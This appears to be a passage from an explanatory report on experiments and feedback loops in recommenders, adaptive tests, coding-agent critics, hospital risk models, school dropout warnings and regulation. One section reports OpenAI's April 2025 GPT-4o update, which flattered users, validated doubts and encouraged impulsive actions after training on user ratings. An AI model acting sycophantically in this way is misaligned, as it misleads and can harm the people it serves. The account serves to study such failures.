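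In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that pooled tests could overstate how often people chose a recommender's items by nearly a factor of ten. All three remedies reduced the error. In the main comparison, dividing both users and items helped most and randomising groups helped least. But the other two remedies sometimes introduced new errors in the opposite direction, which randomising groups did not do. Its main drawback was a wider margin of error.

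Training each system only on data from its own users especially disadvantages a new system that gets a small share of users. One solution is to give the old system an equally small group with its own data and leave everyone else out of the comparison. Both systems then have less data to train on, though the shortage may not affect them equally.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) looks for a compromise in online advertising, where a model chooses an advert and bids for the space to show it. A filter lets the new model train on a record from the old model only if the two would have made similar choices. Suppose the old model bid 1.00 for an advert that the new model ranks fourth out of 30, and the new model would have bid 0.70. The disagreement is 3/30 = 0.1 on rank and 0.3 on price, so a filter with a limit of 0.2 on each would drop the record because of the price.

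In live use, filtered training kept click rates and costs per click closer to those of a model trained without interference than full sharing or full separation did. The best limits varied with the setting, so another company would have to find its own.

### Randomising neighbourhoods and weeks

Users can affect one another without any shared training data. If Airbnb tests higher fees on half of the homes in a city, some guests will book homes in the other half instead. Those bookings count as a loss for the first group and a gain for the second, but if every fee had risen, the guests would have had no homes with lower fees to switch to.

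Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured interference bias on Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment at once. They grouped homes that people often viewed in the same search session. In a random 25% of the groups, they assigned fees home by home, and in the rest they gave every home in a group the same treatment. In the home-by-home test, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per home, in units that Airbnb rescaled to hide the true figures. The researchers estimate that 32.6% of this effect was due to interference, which leaves about 0.14. They treat this estimate of the bias as a lower bound because some guests still compare homes in different groups.

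A second experiment, on Airbnb's price suggestions to hosts, shows how much group randomisation can reduce precision. The estimated share due to interference was larger, at 54.2%, but not statistically significant. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, and the experiment could have detected only a very severe bias.

*Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) reports a similar trade-off in video streaming. Randomising each user-video pair gave much smaller standard errors than giving a user the same treatment for every video. But it made treatment effects look systematically larger, as one would expect if the treatment of one video affected the next.

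Sometimes even a neighbourhood is too small a unit to randomise. If a delivery company gave half of a city's customers faster service, it would take couriers away from the other half. A switchback experiment instead gives the whole city one randomly chosen version in each period. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that this treats the city as a single unit, so customers in different groups no longer compete. But one period can affect the next, which is called carryover. For example, a customer may see a product under the old recommender and buy it under the new one. On the video site, the greedy recommender would start with whatever the exploring one had learned the week before, so a switchback would still need separate logs.

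Switchbacks also provide less evidence than their size suggests, as *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out. Ten cities that switch daily for four weeks give only 280 city-days to compare, even if customers place a million orders. More orders per day average out differences between customers, but not the effect of a storm that hits the whole city.

According to *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), unequal city sizes multiply the variance from such shared shocks by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of city size divided by the mean. For three cities with 1,000 orders each and one with 5,000, the factor is 1.75, so the four cities give about as much precision as 2.3 cities of equal size.

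### Effects that take months

A new system may look good at first because it is new, or bad because people haven't learned to use it. In the earlier example of users who tire of article B, an A/B test that counted total clicks would favour B over article A if it stopped within the first 16 visits, and A if it ran longer.

A company can measure how using a new system changes users over time by moving a second random group to it a few months after the first. On any later day, both groups have the same system and face the same outside conditions, so a difference between them must come from how long they have used it.

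A company can also run a long-term holdout, keeping a small random share of users on the old system for months after everyone else has switched. This can reveal harm that develops slowly, but those users miss any improvements, and the company has to maintain two systems. Sharing data between the systems can also distort the comparison. If the video site launched the exploring recommender and kept 1% of users on the greedy one with the pooled log, the holdout would get 20% and the launch would look like a mistake.

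Few companies want to wait months for every decision, so they use short-term stand-ins, such as clicks in place of satisfaction a year later. A stand-in is reliable if the change being tested affects the long-term outcome only through the stand-in. Clickbait fails this condition because it also reduces users' trust. A company's past long experiments can show whether a stand-in predicted the long-term outcome, but only for the kinds of change that the company tried.

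The choice of measure matters more as tests become easier to run. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that propose changes to its recommenders, write the code and judge the results with live A/B tests. In three weeks they turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch, which raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%. A change can be rejected because of its effect on other measures. But keeping whatever raises viewing time still risks selecting for systems that change users' tastes, as described earlier, and agents can speed up that selection. The process will also keep some changes that do nothing. If 100 useless ideas reached a live test, two or three would look like significant improvements at the usual 5% level.

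### Two experiments on political feeds

Researchers can also test a ranking system without the platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which included promoting posts that bridge political divides and adding news from reliable sources. Industry experience suggests people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the researchers believe they measured lasting effects.

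On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An index of partisan hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The study found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

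Three of the ten outcomes the researchers had registered in advance changed significantly. The result for hostility met only the 5% threshold, which at least one of ten independent outcomes would meet by chance about 40% of the time. The result is more credible than this suggests because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and two earlier experiments found effects of similar size.

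The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. It also left the rest of each platform unchanged, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, but a test on individual users can't confirm that.

The other experiment shows why studies need to account for carryover. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative among the 1,206 users who had previously used the chronological feed, but switching it off had no comparable effect among the 3,759 who already used the algorithm.

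A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. A switchback that alternated the two feeds would therefore compare the algorithm with a chronological feed that the algorithm had already changed. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so differences between the people may explain part of the asymmetry.

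### Moving users to the apparent winner

An adaptive experiment gives more users to the versions that seem to be doing best. This can save time and spare people a bad version, but the overall averages can mislead when conditions change. Suppose 5,000 people get version A on Friday and 5,000 get version B, and 10% click with A and 11% with B. The company then gives B to 9,000 of Sunday's 10,000 users and A to the rest. Everyone clicks half as often on Sundays, so the rates are 5% for A and 5.5% for B. Over both days, A's average is 9.2% and B's is 7.5%, although B was better each day.

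*AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for adaptive methods built from real experiments. One part uses 78 A/B tests by the fashion retailer ASOS, which yield 241 settings because most tests tracked several measures. Each simulated experiment has ten versions and ten periods of half a day or a day. Results arrive in batches of 10,000 users, so a method can change its allocation only between periods. At the end, the method picks a version, and its loss is the difference between that version's average result over the whole experiment and the best version's.

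Every adaptive method tested did worse than giving each version the same number of users. Methods that took the date into account came close, while those that ignored it did much worse. Delayed feedback caused much of the shortfall, since one of the date-aware methods clearly beat equal allocation when it could update after every user.

On other data, all the adaptive methods beat equal allocation at finding the group whose doctor visits rose most with public health insurance, but equal allocation did better at finding which of 95 places gained the most profit from small loans. AExGym shows that delay and shift from outside causes can cancel the advantages of an adaptive method. Its ASOS settings do not test shift caused by the method itself, because they replay recorded averages, so showing a version to more people never changes how later users respond to it.

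### The update that users liked

A well-randomised test can still lead to a bad decision if it measures the wrong outcome. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it.

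Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation before launch measured it. The company chose the positive figures over the testers' impressions and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

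OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had combined badly. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's A/B tests included the same ratings among their measures, so they were prone to the same bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

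OpenAI did not publish the size, length or results of the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer test would have revealed the problem. A longer test using the same ratings might not have helped if people kept liking the flattery. The company has since added evaluations for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over such behaviour even when A/B results look good.

### Can a benchmark stand in for real outcomes?

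For AI agents that write software, a real outcome might be whether a project accepts their code. Such outcomes arrive late and are often missing, so developers may want a model, called a critic, to predict them from a record of the agent's work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics trained on benchmark tasks could do this.

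The researchers divided real conversations with coding agents into about 152,000 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's message that it had finished. They knew whether the project had accepted the proposed change for 6% of these, and they knew how much of the agent's code survived in the final version for 4%. Some critics also learned to recognise 24 features of the work, such as too little testing or a frustrated user.

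The table gives each critic's chance of scoring a successful piece of work above an unsuccessful one, where 0.50 is chance.

| What the critic learned from | Change accepted | Code survived |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real use, outcomes only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real use, outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the training method |

Critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing a benchmark's tests is a different goal from producing code that people keep. That is plausible, but these critics also had far less training data, with 4,238 runs compared with about 150,000 pieces of real work for the other critics. They also did worse than random choice on benchmark tasks. When they picked the best of eight attempts, their pick succeeded 45.6% of the time,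 compared with 57.9% for a random pick. Training both kinds of critic on equal amounts of data would show how much of the failure comes from the benchmark itself.

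## How is a warning system judged when acting on it changes the outcome?

A hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% risk of a serious infection. Without treatment, 400 of them would fall ill, so the forecast is accurate. Doctors treat all 1,000, the treatment halves the risk, and 200 fall ill. Anyone who compares the forecast with the hospital's records will conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two.

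Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 40% of patients will fall ill, and doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 30%. With treatment, 200 of 1,000 patients fall ill. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version predicts 20%, so doctors stop the treatment and 400 of the next 1,000 patients fall ill. Retraining on those patients restores the 40% forecast, and the cycle starts again. The hospital averages 300 cases per 1,000 patients, compared with 200 if it had kept the original model.

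The 40% forecast is self-defeating because it leads people to prevent what it predicts, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast leads them to bring it about. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After being retrained on such cases, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

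Sometimes a forecast doesn't change the outcome but still prevents doctors from learning whether it was right. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withdrawing it changes only how the patient dies, but nobody sees what would have happened with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes such cases in its definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### When a worse score means better care

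Hospitals usually check a model's calibration and its discrimination. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match how often patients fall ill, so that 40% of the patients with a forecast of 40% do. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the model forecasts a higher risk for a patient who falls ill than for one who doesn't, with ties counting as half.

Suppose the hospital also has 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, whom doctors don't treat. If doctors ignored the model, its AUC, a measure of discrimination, would be 0.70. Treating the high-risk patients keeps 200 of them well, which lowers the AUC to 0.60 and also makes calibration worse.

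A prediction model's AUC can rise even when using the model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that has given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most. Those patients then die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises its AUC.

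Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive for six months. Without it, 60 and 20 survive. Under the new policy, 20 more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means harm:

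| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

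The infection model belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. The table holds only when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet these conditions, so the table is more useful as a warning against judging a model by its AUC alone than as a way to diagnose a real system. In simulations under the same conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects.

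They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, either doctors treat the same patients as before or the changes in treatment don't affect outcomes. So in their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated has been useless. With more features the conclusion is less certain, because a treatment could help some patients and harm others with the same score, leaving the average unchanged.

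### When retraining helps and when it hurts

Retraining can work well when the shift isn't caused by the model's own forecasts. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts from emergency triage whether a patient will need a hospital bed. Over a simulated deployment from 2018 to 2023, the average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Because the deployment was simulated, the forecasts couldn't influence whom the hospital admitted.

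*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) simulated doctors acting on a model's forecasts while patients' risks drifted. It compared three strategies: never updating the model, retraining it on everyone, and retraining it only on a holdout set of patients who had no risk scores. Without updates, costs rose as the model became outdated. Retraining on everyone made them rise dramatically, because the model learned from patients whom its warnings had protected. Retraining on a holdout set kept them low, apart from short spikes while some patients went without scores. The researchers chose the size of the drift and of the treatment effect, so the result doesn't show how often retraining on everyone is worse than never updating.

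Retraining can also settle on a stable but poor result, as it did with the loan sizes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%, because that score prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The patient would keep getting too little treatment.

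### Alarms after launch

Hospitals can also monitor a model continuously and investigate when something seems wrong. A common tool is the CUSUM chart, which adds up small shortfalls until they pass a limit. If at least a share c of flagged patients should fall ill, the chart tracks

C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − y_i), for i from τ to t

where y_i is 1 if flagged patient i falls ill and 0 otherwise, and τ is the patient at which the problem may have begun. In the infection example c is 0.4, but only 20% of treated patients fall ill, so the sum grows by about 0.2 per patient. With a limit of 20, the alarm would go off after roughly 100 patients, even though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

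Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, looked for better charts for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who see the forecast can book a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. The proposed charts ask whether the forecasts are right for each of these options separately. Feng and colleagues compared three standards:

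- The model's warnings and all-clears are right often enough on average.
- They are right often enough in each of several named groups of patients.
- The predicted risks are not too extreme for any group.

The first two give extra weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their records, as in off-policy evaluation. The third doesn't need these weights.

Feng and colleagues tested each standard both when doctors chose the treatment and when it was assigned at random. In 12 simulated settings, patients' risks suddenly changed after the 500th patient. A chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a change affecting all patients, partly because the follow-up appointments had already made the warnings look less accurate. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, those using the third standard were consistently the best at detecting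 the change. Random assignment helped only when the change affected the treatment that doctors rarely chose.

A hospital may therefore be able to monitor a model without randomising anyone's care. But the third standard can raise an alarm over a small group for which the model was never accurate. When doctors choose the treatment, it also assumes that the records contain everything that affects both their choices and the outcome. The simulations did not test what happens when this assumption fails.

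### Patients without a score

The hospital can use a holdout set to collect data that the model hasn't influenced. Suppose the hospital chooses 100 of the 1,000 patients at random and calculates no score for them. If doctors then treat none of the 100, about 40 fall ill, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 50. That is enough to reject the misleading 20% forecast, but about 20 of the 40 would have stayed well if doctors had treated them like the other patients.

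Doctors can still treat the unscored patients on their own judgement. If they treated half of them at random, about 30 would fall ill, and a model trained on the holdout set would predict 30%. That would be the risk under ordinary care without the model, and a doctor who mistook it for the risk without treatment would underestimate the danger. The hospital can't simply use patients who had a score but went untreated, because doctors probably had reasons for not treating them.

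A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. If N people need care before the next update and n of them are in the holdout set, the total number of cases is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the risk for someone without a score and k₂(n) is the average risk for everyone else when their model comes from n people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method of calculation gave a best holdout size of 10,271, and another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, 8,172 and 8,164, so a hospital system would not need to find the exact optimum. They had no access to the original patients' data and used artificial data made to resemble it.

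Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a score that could help patients from a small holdout set can be more ethical than giving it to everyone, because the harm of missing information is limited to a few people, while a badly updated model affects everyone. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept this argument for some models and reject it for others.

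Chislett and colleagues find it easier to defend a holdout set, a group of patients left without scores, for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year. GPs see the scores monthly and weigh them against a lot of other information, so the harm from a missing score is probably small and slow. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its forecast every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need life-saving treatment immediately. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set unacceptable there, even with consent, which patients this ill could hardly give freely.

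Asking for consent also creates a statistical problem, because volunteers tend to differ from other patients. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random avoids this and gives neighbours the same care, but it can make care depend on where patients live. Randomised trials are usually justified on the grounds that doctors don't know which treatment is better. That justification is missing here, because a hospital that keeps updating a model presumably believes the model helps. Chislett and colleagues conclude that never updating, updating without a holdout set and updating with one all violate some ethical principle, so hospitals have to weigh the risks in each case.

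### Predicting both risks, or testing the whole policy

Another approach is to have the model predict two risks for each patient, such as 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Both numbers would remain correct after doctors acted on them. Comparing them would also identify who benefits from treatment, which a single risk score can't do, as the radiotherapy example shows.

But the model needs data on similar patients with and without treatment, and such data become scarce once doctors follow its advice. Balcarcel and colleagues say the data should ideally come from randomised trials. Ordinary records would work only if they included doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others, and Chislett and colleagues think no part of the health care system yet has records that complete. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite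 a poor forecast, but these patients may have looked stronger to their doctors than their records suggested.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. In the infection example, researchers would find 200 cases per 1,000 patients with the model and 400 without it. They would not need to settle what the score means or record every treatment.

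Such trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. If a trial finds no benefit, the forecasts may be wrong, doctors may be ignoring them, or the treatment may not work. To tell these apart, the hospital also has to record how often doctors follow the model's recommendations.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

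Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system, DEWS, from 2012 to 2023. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-grade students. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.80.

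The scores ranked students in roughly the right order but understated their chances of graduating. In groups with an 80% graduation rate, the predicted chance was around 35% for White students and around 60% for other students. A school that first helped the students with the lowest predicted chances would therefore have put White students ahead of others who were equally at risk.

Most of the 45-point gap between forecast and outcome must have come from errors in the model rather than from schools helping the students they were warned about. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label by comparing students just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise nearly identical. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. Even the top of that range is far too small to explain the gap.

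The interval includes zero, so DEWS may have had no effect on graduation. The estimate uses only 1,888 students near the cutoff and measures the effect of one label, not of having the system. It also can't show what kind of help worked, because *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

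Better forecasts might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues found that information about schools and districts was almost enough to identify the students who needed help, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that directing help to struggling schools would have raised graduation rates at least as much as individual scores did. This assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate.

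### German job seekers and the limits of a guarantee

Many employment offices predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer those people training. If the training works, it makes the forecasts wrong. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on how far a model's error on the whole population exceeds its error on a sample that has reacted to the model. The bound grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change.

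They illustrate the bound with 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3. These changes account for 0.29 of that, and the limited size of the sample accounts for 0.01. The guarantee is loose, since a forecast of 50% for everyone has an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

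In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated training between 1% and 50% of another group and assumed that everyone trained found work. The guarantee became weaker as the office helped more people. They present both exercises only as illustrations. The records contain no past forecasts, so it is impossible to tell from them whether a forecast caused any of the 1,816 changes, and the bound is a worst case, not a measured error.

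### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. It is less clear whether Article 15 covers a hospital model that stays fixed until someone replaces it with a retrained version. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime.

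Under the original Act, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the amended text for the dates that apply to them.

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, proposed letting developers update models without a new approval each time, provided they monitored performance. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) called this "potentially seriously flawed", because ordinary retraining can make a model underestimate the risks it helped to reduce. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the FDA's 2021 and 2023 principles still focused mostly on predictive performance.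 A regulator who relied on that measure could question the infection model and approve the radiotherapy model.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Five of the ten researchers on the monitoring chart study worked at the agency, so people there know about the problem of treatment effects, although the study does not represent FDA policy.

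Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that regulators could sometimes require hospitals to track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as a model's accuracy. That would have revealed the withdrawn radiotherapy and the extra deaths, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate a model's effects from other changes in care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues report that the United Kingdom regulates a model as a medical device if it prescribes an action, so many developers offer their scores for information only. Each doctor then decides how to respond, which makes the model's effect on patients harder to measure.
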